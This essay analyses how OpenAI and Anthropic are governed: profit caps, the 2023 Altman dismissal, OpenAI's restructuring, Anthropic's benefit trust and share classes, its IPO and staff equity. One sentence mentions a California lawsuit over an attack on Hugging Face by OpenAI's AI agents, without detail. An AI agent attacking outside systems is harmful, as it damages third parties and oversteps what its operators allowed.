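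The partnership's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at a time. When the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, as in decisions about payouts, only directors without a stake could vote.

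Each partner also agreed to a profit cap, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times the amount they invested.

The announcement left OpenAI free to change this structure "as the world changes". Glaeser and Shleifer had argued that a nonprofit's promise reassures people only if the founder cannot convert the organisation later, so this freedom was a serious gap. OpenAI also said it would focus on new technology instead of commercial products and hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to make a return. By the end of 2020 it was selling access to its language model GPT-3.

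### When the caps would have taken effect

A cap of 100 times the original investment can matter, because a company's first investors reach it if the company's value grows a hundredfold and later investors don't dilute their stake. If later funding rounds halve the first investors' percentage, the value has to grow two hundredfold. OpenAI did not publish its value at the first round, so the table uses three possible values.

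| OpenAI's value when the first investors bought | Value at which they reach the cap, without dilution | Value if later rounds halve their percentage |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| $2 billion | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| $3 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |

By October 2025 OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. On most of these assumptions, the first investors' stakes would have reached the cap by then, at least on paper. (The cap applied to money paid out, and OpenAI had no profits to distribute.) The cap would have begun to restrain those investors at about the time OpenAI removed it.

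OpenAI expected to give later investors lower multiples, and Fortune (2019) reported that their caps would differ. A post on the forum GreaterWrong, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, says that OpenAI negotiated each cap with the investor, and that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". A later investor with a low multiple can reach the cap before an earlier investor with a high one. For example, an investor who bought at a $20 billion valuation with a cap of eight times their investment would reach it at $160 billion, while one who bought at $2 billion with a cap of 100 times would reach it at $200 billion.

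OpenAI also loosened the terms. The Economist reported in 2023 that the first investors' cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 250 times after five years and over 600 times after ten. Few investments return 20% a year for a decade, so a cap rising this fast would take little from investors who had reached it. The increases would have come out of the nonprofit's share, since it owned everything above the cap.

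### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. Their announcement said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. The Decoder later reported that the board had partly come to question his leadership and his influence over company decisions.

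Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but most of OpenAI's employees opposed the decision. By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft publicly promised the signatories jobs at matching pay.

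Late on Tuesday the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers as a director.

The staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was about to hold a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. If an employee had $2 million of shares to sell and thought Altman's departure had cut the chance of the sale going ahead from 95% to 40%, her expected proceeds from the sale had fallen by $1.1 million. Signing the letter could help save the sale, and if the threat failed, she could take a job at Microsoft. Once most of her colleagues had signed, refusing would also have been conspicuous.

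But the board had given the staff almost nothing to weigh against the money. Elon Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about the dismissal in October 2025. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of it came from Mira Murati, the technology chief, and he had not checked all of it with the others involved. He also testified that the board was inexperienced and had rushed, and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

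Toner gave further examples in 2024, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the episode found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him. The new directors had commissioned the review after he was reinstated, so they were hardly neutral, but Sutskever's testimony also fits the finding about trust.

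Loyalty to Altman, money and the board's silence all gave staff reasons to threaten to leave, and the number of signatures does not show how much each reason mattered. The silence probably mattered a great deal, because the directors were asking hundreds of people to accept a possible loss of millions of dollars based on one sentence. If the directors had published the evidence and the staff had still threatened to leave, it would be easier to blame the money.

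In their letter, staff complained that the directors had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". This could have been true under the 2019 agreements, in which every employee had accepted that the mission came first, even if they lost their stake. The agreements determined who would get paid, but they could not oblige anyone to keep working, and the directors would have had little left to control if the staff had gone.

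### From a planned separation to a new kind of control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business, which would become a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and spend its money on health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites press reports that put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company.

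To make this change, OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. An ordinary company's founders could have made it with their investors' agreement. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She opened a review in October 2024, when news of a possible conversion first came out.

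In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions". OpenAI had already dropped its plan to end nonprofit control before it sent that letter, announcing on May 5 that the nonprofit would control the new public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

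The nonprofit's proposed stake also grew. In September, Taylor announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that it would exceed $100 billion (Taylor, 2025). The advocacy group Public Citizen still asked the attorneys general to reject the plan, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had in practice been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

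### What the nonprofit gave up and received

When OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held 27%, worth about $135 billion according to Fortune (2025). Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. They all own ordinary stock, without the earlier caps on profit.

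The Foundation exchanged a right to everything above the caps for a share of every dollar, so whether it made a good trade depends on how well OpenAI does. The table assumes that the caps of all the investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, though OpenAI has never disclosed the real total. It leaves out the nonprofit's small earlier ordinary stake, reportedly about 2%.

| Total value of OpenAI to its owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's 26% |
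|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the Foundation is better off under the new arrangement unless OpenAI becomes worth more than about $1.35 trillion, in which case the Foundation is much worse off. OpenAI had introduced the caps because it expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI gave up the nonprofit's claim to that extra value, which the caps were meant to secure.

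Taylor defended the trade in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) by arguing that the Foundation would have money to spend before AGI arrives. This is reasonable, since a right to profits above a distant ceiling does not pay for research today.

The Foundation could recover some of the lost upside through its warrant for further shares, which is triggered if the share price rises tenfold. From a starting value of $500 billion, that rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issues new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant's 15-year deadline gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

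The nonprofit also lost some powers. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's licence, which left open the possibility of not selling it at all. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run until 2032 and include AGI. The nonprofit can still object to an AGI system on safety grounds, but it no longer has a general right to decide what happens to AGI.

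### What Delaware and California required

The two states' agreements mostly overlap. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms in the most detail, and Not For Private Gain identified several limits in those terms.

| Subject | What the states required | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and can remove them | A two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove them, up to a third of the board in 12 months |
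| Safety and security decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The rule does not explicitly cover other conflicts, such as lobbying |
| Model releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes or halt a release, even if it meets the company's own risk thresholds | An unpublished document from 2024 defines some of the committee's powers |
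| Changes of control or mission | The Foundation must approve them, and California gets at least 21 days' notice | The notice period gives California time to respond but not an automatic veto |
| The Charter | The company must publish it as the principles for carrying out its mission | It is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not bind the company |
| Reporting | The company must publish a report on its mission each year, and its senior managers must be available to California every quarter | The report need not cover particular safety decisions |

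The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance its purpose against profit. In the earlier example of a company that could earn an extra $500 million by skipping three months of tests, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that money. They could still argue that it would pay for safer models later, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the real motive was safety or profit.

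Shareholders' power to remove directors seems to pose a limited threat to the Foundation's control. The Foundation holds 26%, so the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds, which they could not do without Microsoft. They also could not choose the replacements, because only the Foundation appoints directors. The two-thirds threshold would become easier to reach if new share sales greatly reduced the Foundation's percentage.

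A bigger weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so when they review the company's decisions, they are largely reviewing their own. At first, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also joined the company's board. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, may attend the company's board meetings and see its papers, but he has no vote there. The states required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board.

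The Foundation can also give up its power voluntarily. Its rights come from special Class N shares, and the California agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to keep them. Its directors are less firmly bound than those of a typical Danish foundation are by their charter, though they would have to justify to the attorneys general any decision to give up the shares.

### Musk v. OpenAI

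Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024 over its change from a charity into a profitable business. A victory could have undone the restructuring. After three weeks of testimony in May 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case.

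The jury ruled against Elon Musk on the timing of his lawsuit and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had argued that Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Musk said he would appeal, but appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge thought the jury had "a substantial amount of evidence" for its finding, DW reported.

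In a 2017 journal that became part of the court record in the case, Brockman wondered what would bring his wealth to $1 billion. He also wrote that it would be a lie to claim commitment to the nonprofit and then switch to a for-profit a few months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's side had taken such passages out of context. When Brockman wrote them, the founders were arguing with Musk about who would control a for-profit company. The journal is good evidence that at least one founder was thinking about personal wealth two years before the caps, but it does not show whether money later influenced any decision about safety.

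Altman's position is harder to explain by greed. He told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and the directors who dismissed him six months later complained about his honesty. A profit cap does not limit influence or a place in history, which a chief executive may want at least as much as money.

### Whether the nonprofit can still refuse

Critics think the events of 2023 showed that the nonprofit could not control the business. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board did try when it dismissed Sam Altman, but its failure supports his argument more than it weakens it. Former board members Toner and McCauley reached a similar view, writing in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of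 profit.

Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, was concerned that even the revised plan of May 2025 would weaken the nonprofit. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the business directly. Now it mainly appoints the people who manage the business, and they must also consider shareholders except on safety matters.

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen, gives some support to the opposite view. It found that foundation-owned Danish companies did better when the foundation kept more distance from management. If this applies to OpenAI, a Foundation that steps back from daily management could still be an effective owner. But the finding concerns financial performance, and it also counts against having nearly the same people on both boards.

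The Foundation has powers that no ordinary shareholder has. Not For Private Gain still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission, but called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, mainly because of the safety committee's authority. The attorneys general can also go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. California has already used its general powers against OpenAI. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, names both the Foundation and the company.

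The committee's veto may also be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. If the committee delayed one model by two months, most employees would keep their jobs, their boss and nearly all the value of their shares, so they would be much less likely to threaten to leave than in 2023, when hundreds did. The committee could also cite a specific test result, whereas the old board cited a general loss of trust that it did not explain.

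In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, to its board and safety committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Having said this publicly, he is unlikely to approve every proposal, but he has only one vote. He also asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify from outside.

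It is still difficult to tell from outside whether the committee quietly obtains important changes before each launch or approves every launch without question. The committee has the final word on releases, but Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents when Christiano joined, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. OpenAI could show which it is by publishing the committee's decisions and reasons after each release.

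### The postponed stock market listing

OpenAI prepared for a public listing during 2026. In July it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September it ruled out listing that year. *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) linked the decision to concern about the pace of AI development, and Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

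If safety was the reason, this would be a case of the company making a sacrifice for its mission. But OpenAI was also having trouble getting the valuation it wanted. Investors were offering $1.2 trillion while it hoped for $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). By December it had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it expected. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company now expected to list in the first half of 2027.

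Raising $20 billion at that valuation would reduce the Foundation's stake by less than a fiftieth. A listing need not affect its right to appoint directors, which comes from its special shares. Staff would be affected more, because they could sell their shares on the open market. Dismissing the chief executive would no longer put a single long-awaited tender offer at risk, as it did in 2023, but every employee could see within minutes how the decision had affected the value of their shares.

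## Anthropic's benefit trust and its stock market listing

OpenAI postponed its stock market listing, but Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a for-profit company, so it has never had a nonprofit parent. Its founders share control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Why Anthropic created the trust

The reasoning in Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, resembles the economic theory of limited liability. Customers, workers and suppliers can demand better terms from a company that puts them at risk, but members of the public have no contract with it to negotiate. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests, but they are not accountable to the public, since only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them.

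Anthropic created a trust to serve as a shareholder with no interest in making money. The trust has places for five trustees and holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove directors. It was to choose one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by lawyers who helped design it, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Anthropic promised the trust a majority of the board within four years. The board now has seven seats, and the trust has the right to fill four of them.

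Anthropic did not expect the trustees to take part in ordinary business decisions. It had in mind extreme situations in which the company's leaders might put being first to market above everything else. The trust could then use its power over the board to make sure the leaders checked a model for catastrophic risks. The trustees can give advice and replace directors, but they cannot order a test themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's listing documents explicitly deny the trustees authority over strategy or daily management.

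The trustees would not gain money from an early release, so they lack the economic models' main motive for carelessness, but they would not lose money from an accident either. The New England bankers were more careful when their own wealth was at risk, whereas the trustees mainly risk their reputations. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, removing the profit motive helps only if the person in charge already cares about quality, so the trust's effect on safety depends heavily on who the trustees are.

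### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

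The first group included Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. By October 2026 four of the five places had occupants:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

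Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the listing documents, that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair. The trustees do not need a background in machine learning to judge whether a director is honest and competent, and Bernanke has made unpopular decisions in a crisis. But if the company's researchers disagreed about whether a test result was alarming, the trustees would have to rely on someone else's judgment.

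### Whether shareholders could override the trust

Under a major exception in the 2023 announcement, big enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

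Anthropic defended the override in the announcement itself, calling the trust an experiment and writing that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. The supermajorities required for an override would rise as the trust gained power, because the stakes would be higher and there would be less need for changes. This is a reasonable argument for some override, since trustees who choose their own successors could also go wrong. But without knowing the thresholds, nobody outside could tell whether the override was usable only in an emergency or gave investors an easy way to get rid of the trust.

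Later readers found no override in the company's certificate of incorporation. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust's stock could not be converted into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. Any way to dismantle the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still not public in early October 2026. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have restricted the trust's choice of directors.

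Companies have very little experience with guardians of this kind. Fortune (2026), discussing a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counted only three for-profit companies that had ever given mission guardians power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it, and later accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive for supporting its political activism. Three cases are too few to calculate a failure rate, but OpenAI's directors also found in 2023 that a legal right was not enough to defeat people backed by money and staff.

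### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, set out five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) explained several of the rules for these classes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Full | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists |
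| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one share | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company that the seven founders own, with one share | None | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the seats the trust does not fill |
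| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to pension funds, for example, the funds would get votes that Amazon never had. They still could not outvote the founders, because issuing or converting shares does not dilute Class F.

The listing gave the founders more voting power. Before it, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Common shareholders elected two directors, and investors with preferred shares elected a third. The founders' share now normally decides all three elections, so outside investors have lost the seat that Anthropic created for them in 2023.

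### How the founders' share works

The seven founders can use their 50.1% only if most of them agree. Otherwise, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A shareholders vote 60% to 40% in favour, the founders' votes also split 60–40 and the proposal passes. Disagreement among the founders would therefore give ordinary shareholders influence that they do not normally have under this structure.

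The founders' share disappears once their jointly owned company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. While all seven are members, any four can direct the share's votes. If only three remained, two would be enough, and those two could be Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president.

When the founders' share ends, the directors will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace the whole board at one meeting. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's relative power should increase as the founders leave. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share ends or falls into the wrong hands. Directors would still have to follow the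 company's rules on its public benefit purpose in either case.

Technology companies often give founders extra votes. Lichtenberg reported figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have lagged by 2.4 points. This difference may exist because investors let founders keep control of the most promising companies. The figures also measure only shareholders' returns, not whether founders with secure control take more care to avoid harming other people.

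### Who could win a disagreement

Suppose the founders want to release a model, but the four directors the trust chose think it needs another three months of testing. The four could outvote the other three directors and delay the release. They could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The founders could not use their 50.1% to remove the four directors, because normally only the trust can do that. At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg's votes can decide the election of every director.

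The trust has this majority only if it fills its seats. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. For those five months or so, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, although it had the right to choose a majority. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, according to loops. Amodei could therefore have settled a tied vote over a launch, though presumably not one over his own dismissal.

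Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can also overrule the trust with the employees' support. This makes the employees' Class E votes important, even though employees can use them only on limited matters. OpenAI's staff defeated the board in 2023 by threatening to resign, whereas Anthropic's staff have a formal vote. Many of them also own shares that a long delay could make less valuable, so if the founders asked for their support against a cautious trust, their vote could affect their own savings as well as safety.

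An employee vote could also protect safety. If the trustees became careless or hostile to the mission, the founders and staff could act together to stop them. Requiring employees' agreement is better than letting the founders overrule the trust with their 50.1% alone. How much better depends on whether employees would ever refuse the founders.

It is less clear who has the final word on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on this. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both. OpenAI's agreements with two states include its safety committee's right to halt a release. The trust's directors at Anthropic can make things difficult for a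 chief executive who ignores them, but they may first have to win a vote of the whole board.

### Selling the company

Delaware law ordinarily requires a merger to be approved by the board and then by shareholders with a majority of the votes. At Anthropic, this would normally take the support of both the trust's directors and the founders, and public shareholders could not force a sale of the company. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of any transfer of a majority of the company's shares or of a sufficiently capable model.

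Anthropic's directors would also have more freedom to refuse a high offer for the company than those of an ordinary corporation. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis compared this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argued that even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to own the platform, his offer was so high that they had a duty to accept it.

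A Delaware court supported this distinction in July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, whose shareholders sued after two of its largest lenders took control. The court ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get the highest possible sale price, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). It left open how closely courts should examine such a sale. MPower was far smaller than Anthropic, but this was the first decision of its kind, and Anthropic's directors could cite it if they turned down an enormous bid.

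### Who can enforce the public benefit duty

The same ruling shows how hard it is to win a case against these directors. Delaware law protects a director's decision about how to balance profit and public benefit if the director was informed, had no personal interest in the matter and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. In the earlier example, a company could earn an extra $500 million by skipping tests, at an expected cost to everyone of $1 billion. Its directors could probably defend delaying the release because of the danger to the public. They might also defend releasing the model if they had studied the risk and thought the revenue would pay for valuable safety research.

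Anthropic's directors may also count the $500 million as a gain for shareholders because, unlike OpenAI's directors, they have not been made to agree with an attorney general to ignore such gains.

Delaware lets shareholders sue over this balance only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so 2% would have been worth about $19 billion. Since the listing, about 24,100 shares at the offering price are enough, and many employees probably hold that many. Going public has made the duty much easier to enforce, though only for wealthy shareholders. But a shareholder could equally sue on the grounds that the directors had sacrificed too much profit.

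Success is also hard to measure. Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have pursued their purpose, but the board chooses the standards. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when public benefit became costly. Earlier listed companies of this type offer little guidance. The eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, for example, are much smaller, and their products are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

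### The founders' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic. When the company filed to list, each owned about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and together they held roughly 9% of the company. If they gave away that 80% and kept the rest, they would own less than 2%, but their special share would still have 50.1% of the general vote.

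The pledges reduce what the founders can personally gain from a risky decision, though perhaps not by much. Suppose an early release raised the share price by 10%, adding $2 billion to one founder's holding. She would keep $400 million and give away $1.6 billion. If she valued each dollar she gave away at 50 cents, the increase would be worth $1.2 billion to her instead of $2 billion. If she valued it as much as a dollar she kept, the pledge would give her no extra reason to wait. Unlike a profit cap, the pledge also sets no limit on how much she can keep.

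Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Founders To Keep 50.1% Voting Control After IPO* (2026). That is roughly 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the fund will have more to give away if the value of its shares rises. But the fund's shares have no vote, so its financial interest should have less influence over safety decisions than that of the Foundation, which can appoint directors.

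### The listing and the money behind it

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, above the $70 to $78 range it had announced eight days earlier. This valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The initial sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). When the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks managing the sale had bought another 147 million shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion.

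Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary savers, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold 23.65 million shares, worth about $2 billion, or less than 2% of their holdings. Most of their wealth therefore still depends on the company's future.

Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale at the same time. Some of its suppliers also bought shares, including Google (about $10 billion) and Broadcom (about $1 billion), according to Zinner. Google's purchase was partly an advance on money it had already offered, and it reduced the amount Anthropic could still request, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment and has offered to finance some of the payments. If Anthropic delayed a product and its revenue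 fell, Broadcom could lose as a supplier, a financier and a shareholder.

Zinner estimated that Anthropic would keep about $117 billion from both sales. As at Goldman in 1999, the listing brought in capital that shareholders cannot withdraw, which should help the company survive a delay. But Mowshowitz estimated Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The new money and the $131 billion Anthropic already had add up to less than a third of that. At the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue, although revenue had grown by 45% in three months.

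These commitments weaken the case that Anthropic's voting structure insulates it from commercial pressure. Shareholders cannot dismiss its directors for missing a revenue target, but the company must still pay its suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic could probably afford a pause of a few weeks easily, but a year-long pause, while rivals took its customers, might force it to renegotiate its contracts or raise more money on worse terms.

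### Slowing down while rivals continue

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic does not plan to slow the development of advanced AI unilaterally. It is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it thinks other measures to slow the pace must apply to the whole industry. Its business plan depends on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company warned investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed.

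Companies use these filings to warn investors about anything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't reliably predict how Anthropic would act. Mowshowitz thought the company was downplaying both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Still, the position fits the earlier example, in which safeguards stopped working once a rival might release first.

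The trust may not solve this problem, because Anthropic's mission gives its leaders another reason to keep up with rivals. In 2023 Anthropic argued that it had to build the most advanced models to do effective safety research. It also hoped that its commercial success would encourage rivals to compete on safety. A trustee who accepts this reasoning could sincerely conclude that a long delay would harm humanity as well as shareholders. Removing trustees' financial interest does not protect against a mistaken belief that the company has to beat its rivals.

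No open conflict between the trust and the founders has tested the structure so far. At the listing, Dario Amodei said that an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The lack of conflict could mean that the trustees agree with the founders or that they are unwilling to challenge them. If the trust lost confidence in the board's handling of safety, it could replace one of its directors, and as a listed company Anthropic would have to disclose the change within days.

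## Equity and dissent among employees of AI companies

Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, but the people who build and test its models usually own shares in it. At the leading AI companies, an employee who objects to a launch may risk millions of dollars. Some employees have spoken out anyway, including one who expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Others spoke out after most of their shares had probably vested.

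### How much staff own and when they can sell

OpenAI expected to spend about $6 billion on stock pay in 2025, nearly half its projected revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*. That averages roughly $1.5 million for each of its approximately 4,000 employees. A typical employee probably got much less, because a few researchers are paid far more. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that Meta, Google and Anthropic were offering packages worth $100 million or more.

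Besides the usual four-year vesting schedule, most technology companies have a vesting cliff, a waiting period, normally 12 months, during which anyone who leaves gets no shares. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025, and xAI made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). In December 2025 OpenAI abolished its cliff. According to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), the aim was to let new employees take risks without worrying about losing their jobs before they received any shares.

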